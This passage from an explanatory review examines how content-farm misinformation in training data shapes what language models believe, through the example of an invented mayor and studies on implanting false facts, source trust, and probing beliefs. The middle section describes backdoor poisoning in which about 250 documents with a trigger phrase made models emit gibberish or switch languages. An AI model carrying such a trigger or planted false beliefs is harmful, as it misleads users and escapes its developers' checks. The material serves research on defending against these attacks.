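The abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results do not support that figure at 50%. At most ratios, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. With an even mix, that leaves between about a third and a half of the answers correct, so the true version did at least about as well as the false one. The models' earlier knowledge may have helped the true version. Even when all the new text was false, many answers did not give the false version.

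Models preferred false versions more often as the share of false text grew, which broadly fits frequency matching, but individual facts did not change smoothly. A model often kept its preference for a long time and then switched abruptly. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, though one might expect familiar facts to be the hardest to overwrite. But every fact in this experiment received a similar amount of new text. On the web, a content farm would have to publish far more about the capital of France than about Holt to reach the same ratio of false to true text.

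The experiment is also much harsher than a normal update. All the new text was about the test facts, whereas a developer would mix in a vast amount of unrelated material. After about 1,000 steps, models asked to justify their false answers often produced repetitive fragments, which suggests that the training had damaged more than their knowledge of the facts. Churina and colleagues also trained comparison models without false text, and their scores on a common-sense test changed much less. Such comparisons are necessary because, as *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) points out, even harmless new text can alter a model.

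In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted false claims into a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, when in fact he joined it. For each claim, the researchers generated up to 40,000 documents, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained the model further on the mixture.

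The models typically began to favour a false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible events like the golfer's, they used the claim in related tasks and often defended it when another model argued against it, which is close to a full belief and not just a memorised sentence. This is worrying for well-known people because the original training text had contradicted the claim. But the false documents came last and made up half of the new text, with no accurate reports about the same event among them, and a content farm cannot arrange those conditions in a developer's main training run.

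### Number against proportion

Smaller quantities of text can also have an effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40 false facts. The rate at which the model believed them rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, and then only to 32% with 500.

The best-known evidence that a fixed number of articles might be enough to plant a claim is indirect, because the experiment tested gibberish output rather than belief in a claim. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents through the data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever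 the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked on every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, about 22 times less. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text for two of the model sizes also made little difference. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and when they added malicious examples at a later stage of training.

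The trigger-phrase experiments did not test false facts about people, and no accurate articles about the trigger competed with the malicious documents. Gibberish followed the phrase every time it appeared in training. The malicious documents were a tiny share of the corpus but contained all of its text about the trigger, so the result is consistent with frequency matching. Adding ten articles about Holt's resignation changes the best prediction after "Holt resigned after a", even if the corpus also gains a trillion tokens about cooking.

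The two kinds of proportion have different consequences for public figures. Suppose a farm gets 250 articles with the same false claim into a corpus. If ten accurate articles explain Holt's resignation, frequency matching gives the false version a probability of 0.96. If the farm instead places 250 articles with a similar claim about a president, and 10,000 accurate articles cover the same event, the false version's probability is 0.024.

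The number of articles still matters, because a model has to see a claim often enough to retain it. The near-constant figure of 250 may not apply here, because the malicious documents in the largest model's training data were about a billion tokens apart on average. Twenty articles about Holt in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be roughly 700 times further apart, and Chang and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that such long gaps could prevent learning. The trigger experiments did not test gaps that long. They also did not show whether the effect would survive a developer's later training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack.

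Some evidence from real models suggests that a claim's share of the text about a subject matters, as well as its count. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) examined questions about films, songs and basketball players. For films and songs, accuracy was most closely related to how often the subject and the answer appeared together in training data. But when two pairs had appeared together about equally often, models did better on the pair that accounted for a larger share of its subject's mentions. The study is observational, and it measured how much of the text about a subject covers one true fact, not the balance between true and false versions. None of these studies varied the number of false articles about a person separately from the number of accurate ones, which is the experiment most needed to answer the question.

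### Two versions in one model

A model trained on two conflicting versions of a fact can retain the version it does not favor. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, further trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. The researchers then followed each prediction through the model's layers, the successive steps in its calculation.

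For invented people with one biography, a model's certainty about the answer rose steadily through its layers. For those with two conflicting biographies, it rose until the last few layers, where probability shifted towards competing answers. This shift is broadly what frequency matching predicts when each version appears once. The researchers could sometimes switch a model's answer by replacing its internal values at these layers. This worked much less well for conflicts about real people, places and events, so results for invented people may be a poor guide to how a model stores contradictory facts about a politician.

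In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts that arise naturally when a position changes hands. They collected 8,746 such changes, including new heads of state, company chief executives and sports coaches, and tested four open models with 1.5 to eight billion parameters. Sometimes a model gave more probability to the former office-holder when asked who held the post, but to the current one when the question included a date. This happened in 4% to 10% of cases where a model could produce the newer name, depending on the model, and was most common for heads of state. Adding a date was enough to restore the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts.

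Prominence does not guarantee a correct answer. One possible reason is that a leader who held office for years appears in far more text than a successor who took over shortly before the training data ends. Hossain and colleagues suggest this explanation but tested it only indirectly. Both names were correct at some point, so the model can legitimately use a date to choose between them, but no date would separate Holt's budget dispute from the invented bribe. The wording of a question could still favour one or the other. A model that answers a neutral question correctly may give the bribe when asked about "the scandal that ended Holt's career".

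### The best case for accuracy

The strongest argument that a model will learn the truth depends on rewriters making mistakes independently. Ten accurate articles can then outrank 40 false ones, because each false one gives a different reason. Forgetting may increase that advantage, because a model that sees the true reason ten times and each invented reason only once is likely to forget all the invented ones. The model could then give the true reason a probability above the 0.2 that frequency matching predicts. But if the 40 false articles all repeat the bribe, forgetting favors the false version, because the model forgets the ten accurate articles more easily.

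True statements also tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small model trained on text that grouped true statements with true ones and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then also learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict what came next. The paper also reports supporting evidence from ordinary language models. Training can therefore reward a model for recognising falsehoods, even though the loss has no term for truth. But because training rewards predicting the page, a model that recognises an unreliable page could continue it with more false statements.

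Facts can also support one another across documents. If Holt resigned after a budget dispute, other articles might describe the failed vote, the council's objections and the successor's new budget. A reader would expect a bribe to lead to an investigation and perhaps a trial. A model that has learned the surrounding events might assign the true explanation a higher probability than its frequency alone would suggest.

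Krestnikov found some evidence for this effect. When the mathematical tasks included checks that linked different types of problem, the smallest models preferred the correct answer to a coherent error in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. For models with 86 million parameters, the figures were 60.5% with the checks and 51.4% without. Krestnikov did not calculate the correct answer's share of the total probability for this experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

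In the larger Llama model, too, false claims were harder to implant if they conflicted with what it had already learned. Slocum and colleagues could make it repeat that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but that belief held up less well under challenge than plausible ones did. The probability the model assigned to a false claim before the new training predicted fairly well whether implanting it would succeed.

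True reports protect well-documented people better than obscure ones. A claim that a serving president resigned last year contradicts thousands of articles about later decisions. A claim that a former mayor took a bribe is plausible and may contradict only a few local reports. A content farm's articles can also support one another by mentioning an investigation or quoting a nonexistent official. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, making the false documents consistent with one another and having them state the claim directly did much more to make models believe it than making the documents look realistic.

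## Whether models learn to discount unreliable sources

Frequency matching gives every article equal weight only if the model cannot tell the articles apart. If content farms write differently from newspapers, a model can learn that the two kinds of page give different explanations for Mayor Holt's resignation, and it may also retain more from one kind than the other. In experiments, models do both to some extent. But they tend to favour sources that agree with most of the other text, even when those sources agree because they repeat a common error.

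### Guessing the source from the text

*Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling models through signals added to their training text, gives the example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that doesn't know where a page came from has to infer the source from the words so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, source) × p(source | text)

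Suppose newspapers and content farms have each published half of the articles about Holt. "Bribe" follows "Holt resigned after a" 10% of the time in the newspapers and 90% of the time on the content farms. If the two kinds of article read alike, the model gives "bribe" a probability of 0.5, as frequency matching predicts. If earlier sentences raise the model's probability that the article is from a newspaper to 90%, the probability of "bribe" falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If they instead raise its probability that the article is from a content farm to 80%, the probability of "bribe" rises to 0.74.

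A model like this can give the true version on some kinds of pages and the false one on others, so a chatbot's answer depends partly on which kind of page the conversation resembles. According to *Steerable by Design*, a few Reddit-like sentences in the input could push a model into a "Reddit mode".

### Conflicting biographies in different styles

*Formality is Favored* tested whether style also affects which of two equally common claims a model learns. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of facts, which disagreed on date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer. For each person, five biographies gave one set in one style, such as a newspaper's, and five gave the other set in a different style, such as a novel's. The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these texts, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the two versions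 when they were stated in short, plain sentences. If style had no effect, each style's version would get the higher probability half the time.

| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
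| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

Style therefore changed the outcome in roughly one comparison in ten. The effect varied widely by type of fact, with newspaper style beating social media in 77.6% of comparisons for dates of birth but only 52.5% for employers. It is hard to say whether a reason for resigning is more like a date of birth or an employer.

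Even when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model favoured the newspaper version over the novel's in 64.8% of comparisons, so it was not just matching the style of the test. It also learned faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts when nothing contradicted them.

In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Two Chinese models trained on Chinese biographies also showed the preference, at 57.2% and 60.1%. Today's production models are far larger and may have stronger preferences, but the researchers did not test this. They also trained the models on the biographies only after main training had finished, so the results do not show how much style matters during main training.

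### Agreement with the majority

The researchers suggest that models prefer newspaper style because newspapers usually agree with the rest of the training text, so learning to rely on what newspapers report can help a model predict other documents. To test this, they gave the model a clue with no prior meaning, the name of an invented newspaper.

Some biographies began with "According to" and a name from one of two groups, A and B. For one set of people, the training data also included biographies with no named source, and most of these supported group A's version. Each person in a second set had only one biography from each group, and the two disagreed. Both versions were equally common, so the model could choose between them only by using the sources' records on other people.

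The model favoured group A more strongly as A's majority among the unattributed biographies grew, and had almost no preference when the split was even. It could also learn to tell the two sources apart by a subtler clue, when every biography cited the same publication and only the volume number differed, below 1,000 for one source and above it for the other.

The same method could undo the preference for newspaper style. When unattributed biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, the preference disappeared. When they supported the novels by nine to one, the model favoured the novels. The preference for formal writing does not seem to be fixed in these models, and it changes when another style agrees with more of the data.

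*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with the largest version of GPT-3. The training text described 60 invented chatbots, and two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, further text with no named source supported one outlet's description or the other's. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

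| Share of the 40 chatbots on which the other text supported TechNews | How often the model followed TechNews on the remaining 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In more than nine-tenths of the new disagreements, the model sided with an outlet that had been right three-quarters of the time. It treated the better source as almost always right instead of favoring it in proportion to its record.

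### What content farms gain

Content farms can benefit from both preferences. Their articles imitate newspaper style, and the language models that write them rarely misspell words. Suppose a neighbour who attended the council meeting posts the true reason for Holt's resignation on social media, with a few typos. By the measures in these experiments, the neighbour's post is at a disadvantage against a false rewrite.

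A model that learns to trust sources by how often they agree with other text can also come to trust copies more than the original. Suppose a local newspaper reports on 100 officials, and ten content farms rewrite all its stories. The rewrites are accurate for 90 officials, but for the other ten, including Holt, all the farms repeat the same false claim. The farms then agree with most of the text about all 100 officials, while the newspaper agrees with most of the text about only 90, so the model would trust the farms slightly more.

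If the farms instead make different mistakes, each farm contradicts most of the other text about the officials whose stories it gets wrong, while the newspaper agrees with the majority on all 100 and so looks more reliable. Learning which sources to trust can therefore protect Holt when the farms' errors differ, but it makes shared errors more damaging.

If a content farm copies most stories correctly, it will have a good record of agreement with other sources, and that record makes the few stories it gets wrong more credible.

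A model might instead learn an outlet's reputation from what other people write about it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) looked for evidence of this by counting documents that mention an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts in several open corpora did not match models' rankings of the outlets. The phrase is a crude measure, though, because people also use it when they accuse an outlet of having no standards.

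### When past reliability affects later learning

In the experiments on biographies and chatbots, the sources' records and the new claims were in the same round of training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, put them in separate rounds. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers that used only the aliases. The training data also included statements linking each alias to a famous person, and every statement began with one of two random strings, or tags. Statements with the first tag were always consistent with the answers, while those with the second never were.

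The researchers then trained the model on correct statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers. A third of the statements had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had the reliable tag than if it had the unreliable one. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded this difference. The first round had changed how much the model learned from each kind of document, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

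The effect was small but consistent, and was first noticeable in models with about one billion parameters. How training adjusts the weights may explain it. After the first round, the adjustment that made a reliably tagged statement more probable also tended to improve answers to related questions, more so than the adjustment for an unreliably tagged statement. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the model inferring a source's reliability because this helps account for the rest of its training data.

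In a further test, the researchers made the tags imperfect, so that the reliable tag was right for 95% of aliases and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%. The model then relied more on false statements with the reliable tag than on true statements with the unreliable one, even though other training text directly contradicted the false statements. In the same way, a model could believe a newspaper's false report about Holt over a content farm's correct one.

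A source with no track record may not be at a disadvantage. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. When they combined the two rounds of training, the model did better with the reliable tag. If the first result holds more widely, a content farm could escape a bad record by registering a new domain.

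Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, which have clearer signals of reliability than real web pages. They also warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead a model by appearing to support one another.

### Truthful personas

A corpus contains too many sources for a model to learn a separate record for each. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models group sources. If truthful sources tend to share a style or agree on certain facts, a model can represent them as one type of author, which the researchers call a truthful persona. The model can then infer from a question which type of author would be likely to answer it.

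One test used Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract popular misconceptions. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could predict whether its answer would be true before the model had written anything. The classifier's F1 score was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable.

The researchers also trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of true answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human judges. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help. The true answers had apparently taught the model to answer as a truthful source would, since the facts in them were of no use in the test.

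A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

To find out where a persona might come from, the researchers trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations. Each equation began with the name of its source, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. When some sources nearly always used the true meanings and the rest nearly always used the false ones, the models correctly predicted that a generally truthful source would also be truthful about an operator it had not yet used.

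In a second corpus, three sources were each right about a different pair of operators, so there was no truthful group. A fourth source was right about all three operators it had used, but the model predicted that this source would be wrong about a new operator because the most similar of the other sources was wrong about that operator. Similarly, a content farm may copy football results correctly but garble court cases, so its accuracy in one field could mislead a model about its accuracy in the other.

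The small models also calculated both the true and the false answer to an equation. Classifiers could usually read both from the models' internal values, whichever one the source would give. If larger models store news in this way, later training could make a chatbot choose the true reason for Holt's resignation without teaching it anything new about Holt. But the model would need some way to tell which reason came from the truthful group, and a false rewrite in the style of a newspaper may seem to belong to that group. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind a persona could be superficial.

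### When signs of credibility make no difference

The strongest evidence that models don't discount unreliable sources comes from the larger Llama model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims. One revision of the false documents attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed every sign of authority. The model believed the claims about equally with all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief somewhat on a few tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the reduction.

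The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in absurd claims, such as the false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Yet the model easily recognised that the documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy, so a model can evidently recognise that a page is unreliable and still learn what it asserts.

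These results are compatible with the preferences that smaller models showed, because the new training text contained no rival account for the model to prefer, and no other documents had taught it that such notices predict errors. But the results suggest that a model would learn a content farm's story about Holt, despite the farm's poor reputation, if the corpus contained no other account.

One change did keep the model from believing the false claims. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer relied on the claims. This approach was less effective with documents, but the result suggests that a model can learn that a claim holds only in a particular context.

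### Keeping the source's name in training

A developer could provide such a context by putting each page's domain name before its text. Domain names are easy to obtain because corpora built from Common Crawl usually record where each page came from, but they aren't included when a model is trained on the text alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested a simple form of this in a later paper on how much knowledge a model can store. One-eighth of their training text was useful biographies, in which each person appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The junk reduced how much the model learned from the useful biographies by up to a factor of 20. When the researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of two, and with 300 exposures per person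 it disappeared.

The model learned without being told that the token marked useful text. However, the useful biographies differed from the junk in how often their facts recurred, not in whether those facts were true. A content farm that repeats the bribe claim in hundreds of articles would count as useful by that standard.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text and placed each document's domain name before it for the first 90% of training. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well on a set of general tests as a standard model trained on 50% more text.

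The labels also let the researchers partly control the finished model. On a test of common sense, it answered 60.9% of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. Adding suitable addresses to a standard model's prompts made almost no difference on average, so a developer who leaves the labels out of training can't expect the same benefit from adding them to prompts later.

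Replacing the domain names with meaningless codes also worked, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. To distrust a content farm, a model would have to learn from other text that pages with that label are often wrong, because the name alone would not be enough. The problem of shared errors would remain.

Labels that describe quality directly have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training while quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that scores and topic labels also help if they are detailed enough. The quality scores measure educational value, so a well-written false story could still score well.

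A label helps Holt mainly because a content farm can't remove it by imitating a newspaper. In the earlier example, a model given each article's domain name can assign "bribe" a probability of 0.9 on the farm's site and 0.1 on the newspaper's, even if the articles read alike. Without the label, it has to assign 0.5 on both. But a user's question about Holt comes with no domain name, so the developer would still have to train the model to answer in line with the more reliable sites.

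Labels also treat everything on a site alike. *Space Daily* kept its domain when its owner changed, so articles from before and after the change would carry the same label. A label on MSN's copy of a BNN story would name MSN, not BNN.

The experiments with domain names measured general performance and did not test which of two conflicting news reports a model believes. Researchers could adapt the design of *MAPLE* (2026) to test this. That study trained 33 models on articles with or without the web address, country and continent of each source, and distinguished between giving a model these labels in training and giving them when it answers a question.

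At least one developer keeps source information. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes adding a line before each training example that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The stated purpose is to make training more efficient. The line could distinguish a content farm from a newspaper only if it identifies the individual website rather than a broad category such as "web". Many other companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they do the same.

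## What sensational wording leaves in a model

A model that fails to discount a content farm learns from its wording as well as its facts. Suppose that auditors questioned $4,000 of Mayor Holt's expenses. A careless rewrite might get a detail wrong and print the sum as $40,000. A sensational one might keep the sum but misstate what happened, saying that Holt stole the money. Headlines often make this second kind of error. A model can learn either error without the other, so anyone who checks only the sum could miss the false claim of theft, which is more damaging.

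### How researchers probe a belief

The easiest probe compares probabilities. A researcher gives the model the words "Holt resigned after a" and checks whether "dispute" or "bribe" is more likely to come next. This ranks only the answers the researcher thought of, and it does not show what the model would write. Tian and Rizoiu found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that models from three families sometimes stated a false answer even though the true one had the higher score, but never stated a true answer when the false one scored higher.

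Asking a model directly why Holt resigned can produce a real answer, but that answer can depend on how the question is worded, and the model may decline to give one. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the end of a model's training data, the original model refused about half the time. After training on false claims about those events, it refused only 20% of the time. Scoring only the answers given would miss this drop in refusals.

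An open request, such as one for a short biography, shows what the model produces without a hint. An ordinary user would probably come across a false claim this way. But someone has to read and judge every answer, and a claim missing from one biography may appear in the next.

Researchers can also set tasks that depend on the claim. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also compared training sets of 40,000 documents, some made of paraphrases of a single text and others more varied. Variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the false claim in indirect tasks. Twenty close paraphrases might therefore teach a model to say that Holt stole money, while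 a mixture of news stories, timelines and opinion columns could also lead it to advise against hiring Holt as a treasurer.

Tasks are also imperfect tests of what a model believes, because it can fail one for unrelated reasons and many responses are too ambiguous to interpret. Different probes can also give conflicting results. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

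Researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal values to distinguish statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. For most of the implanted claims, such a classifier labelled the false claim true and the original fact false. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter classifier to detect implanted falsehoods. It caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including three of five about events the model had already known. Even when a classifier detects a difference, the model may still believe the claim, because the difference could come from the style of the artificial documents.

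### Testing the neighbouring facts

A model can answer a question the same way every time and still be easy to mislead. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

Their stricter test also asks about related facts. If p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions, the score is

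score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always gives the budget dispute as the reason for Holt's resignation. It correctly names Holt's successor 90% of the time, correctly describes the council's vote 40% of the time, and correctly says there was no criminal trial 10% of the time. Its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.33, which suggests it has memorised an isolated answer.

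Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions, and tested four models. Among the facts a model always answered correctly, they compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Interference from a single peer lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points for the high-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 points for the low-scoring ones.

The test covers only facts that do not change, so it leaves out questions such as who is mayor now. It measures how firmly a model holds a true answer, but researchers could adapt it to a false one, such as a claim of theft, by asking about the police investigation, charges and trial that would have followed. A model that had absorbed the whole story would invent answers that fit it.

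### The arson story

On 6 January 2020, during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson, the kind of error that a sensational rewrite might produce.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. The model is listed as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in the paper's appendix but as Qwen3.5 in the main text. For comparison, they trained the same model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They ran each version three times with different random settings, then made 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson.

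In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts asserted that police had made arson arrests. Models trained on the corrected posts made the claim in three of 36 answers, and those trained on neutral text made it in one of 36. Thirteen of the 15 false answers responded to requests that did not mention arson. The claim was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine. The number of false answers varied widely between training runs, from two of 12 to eight of 12.

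Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. The models trained on the corrected posts usually avoided the arrest story, but they gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as the models trained on the misleading posts.

### Changing the number and the wording separately

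The Facebook posts changed both the number and the legal wording. To find out which change led the models to learn the arrest story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that paired each number with each wording. They again trained three models on each version, and this time gave each model four requests.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
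|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Alleged charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Alleged charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The arrest wording produced the false story even with the correct number, and the wrong number alone did not produce it. Each row covers only 12 answers, so the difference between 58.3% and 66.7% is a single answer. The large effect of the wording is more reliable because it appeared in all three sets of training runs and again with the earlier 12 requests. With those requests, 14 and 16 of 36 answers contained the arrest story after training on the arrest wording, and none did after training on the charges wording.

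The false wording also replaced the accurate account. Models trained on the charges wording correctly described people as charged in half to two-thirds of their answers, but those trained on the arrest wording never did. Similarly, a rewrite that changes "police questioned Holt" to "police arrested Holt" could replace the accurate account in a model, even if the name, date and town are correct.

Two people labelled the answers without knowing how each model had been trained, and they agreed on every label for the arrest claim. The main weakness is that all the passages concern one story, which names no one. The arrest passages also differed in length from the others.

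### When the number fades

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models trained on the Facebook posts how many people police had charged. They used each answer to decide whether the number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both.

Early in training, 22 of 48 answers gave 183. By the end only three did, mainly because many had changed to 133. Yet the number of wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models had lost the exact figure but still gave a large one. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, which tends to retain the gist of a story longer than its details.

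The misleading posts do not explain the whole rise. Wrong decisions also increased during training on neutral text, from 55 to 68, often because those models answered 133 without having seen the posts. Comparing the models at the end of training is more informative. They made 86 wrong decisions after the misleading posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after the corrected posts. None of the models gave the correct figure at that point.

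### A false answer that rarely affects decisions

A model can also give a false answer to every direct question but seldom use that answer elsewhere. To measure this, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models on the true statements.

The models were then used in a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the country's real capital and the false one. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program always follows the same rule, so its picks can differ only if the model's answers differ. If only one answer is wrong, the program still picks the real capital.

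In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, their answers led to the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, though this was still 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. If belief means relying on a claim across different tasks, most of these models did not believe the false capitals.

The game's tolerance for a wrong answer explains only part of the gap. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models.

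In Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the share of correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Most of the new mistakes were other cities, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead a model to a third. Similarly, a model with two conflicting stories about Holt could reach a conclusion that neither supports.

Some facts passed the direct test even though training had weakened them. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's average lead in those 15 had almost vanished. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. A general knowledge test also showed little of the damage. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points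 lower than its truthfully trained counterpart.

### Correcting the answer

To repair the false beliefs, Tian and Rizoiu continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on text that did not mention the affected countries did not remove the false capitals. The model began 121 of 165 answers with a false capital before this training and 146 afterwards. Training on the true statements restored the correct answers to direct questions, but its effect on decisions depended on how the model had learned the false statements.

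In one experiment, false statements replaced all the true statements about the target countries. After corrective training, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the game they were right on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models that received the same corrective training but had never seen the false statements were right on 88.4%.

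After the correction, the models could barely answer the game's yes-or-no questions, and said "true" about half the time whatever the correct answer was. The false training alone had not caused this failure, because the models had been right on 81% to 94% of boards before the correction. They had not gone back to the false capitals either, since their answers led to those on only 25 of 825 boards. A developer who checked only the direct answers would have considered the repair a success.

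The result was much better when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. This setup is closer to the web, since a content farm adds false articles without deleting accurate ones. For someone as obscure as Holt, though, filtering can remove the few accurate articles and leave only the false ones.

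Each experiment used one small model and three training runs. The same kind of correction also worsened the decisions of Llama and Gemma models that had never been trained on false statements, so in those cases the extra training caused at least part of the harm.

### How tone affects descriptions of people

The bushfire posts accused unnamed arsonists, but models also describe named people in noticeably different tones. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning an interest in tone. In a new conversation, each model rated what the writer of its description probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers also checked the descriptions against Wikipedia to make sure the models had the right person.

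Chinese models answering in Chinese were much less favourable than American models answering in English towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and more favourable towards many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. News coverage is only one possible cause. The published version of *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that the effects of training data, language and moderation policies are hard to separate.

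Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of coverage in *State media control influences large language models*. They further trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

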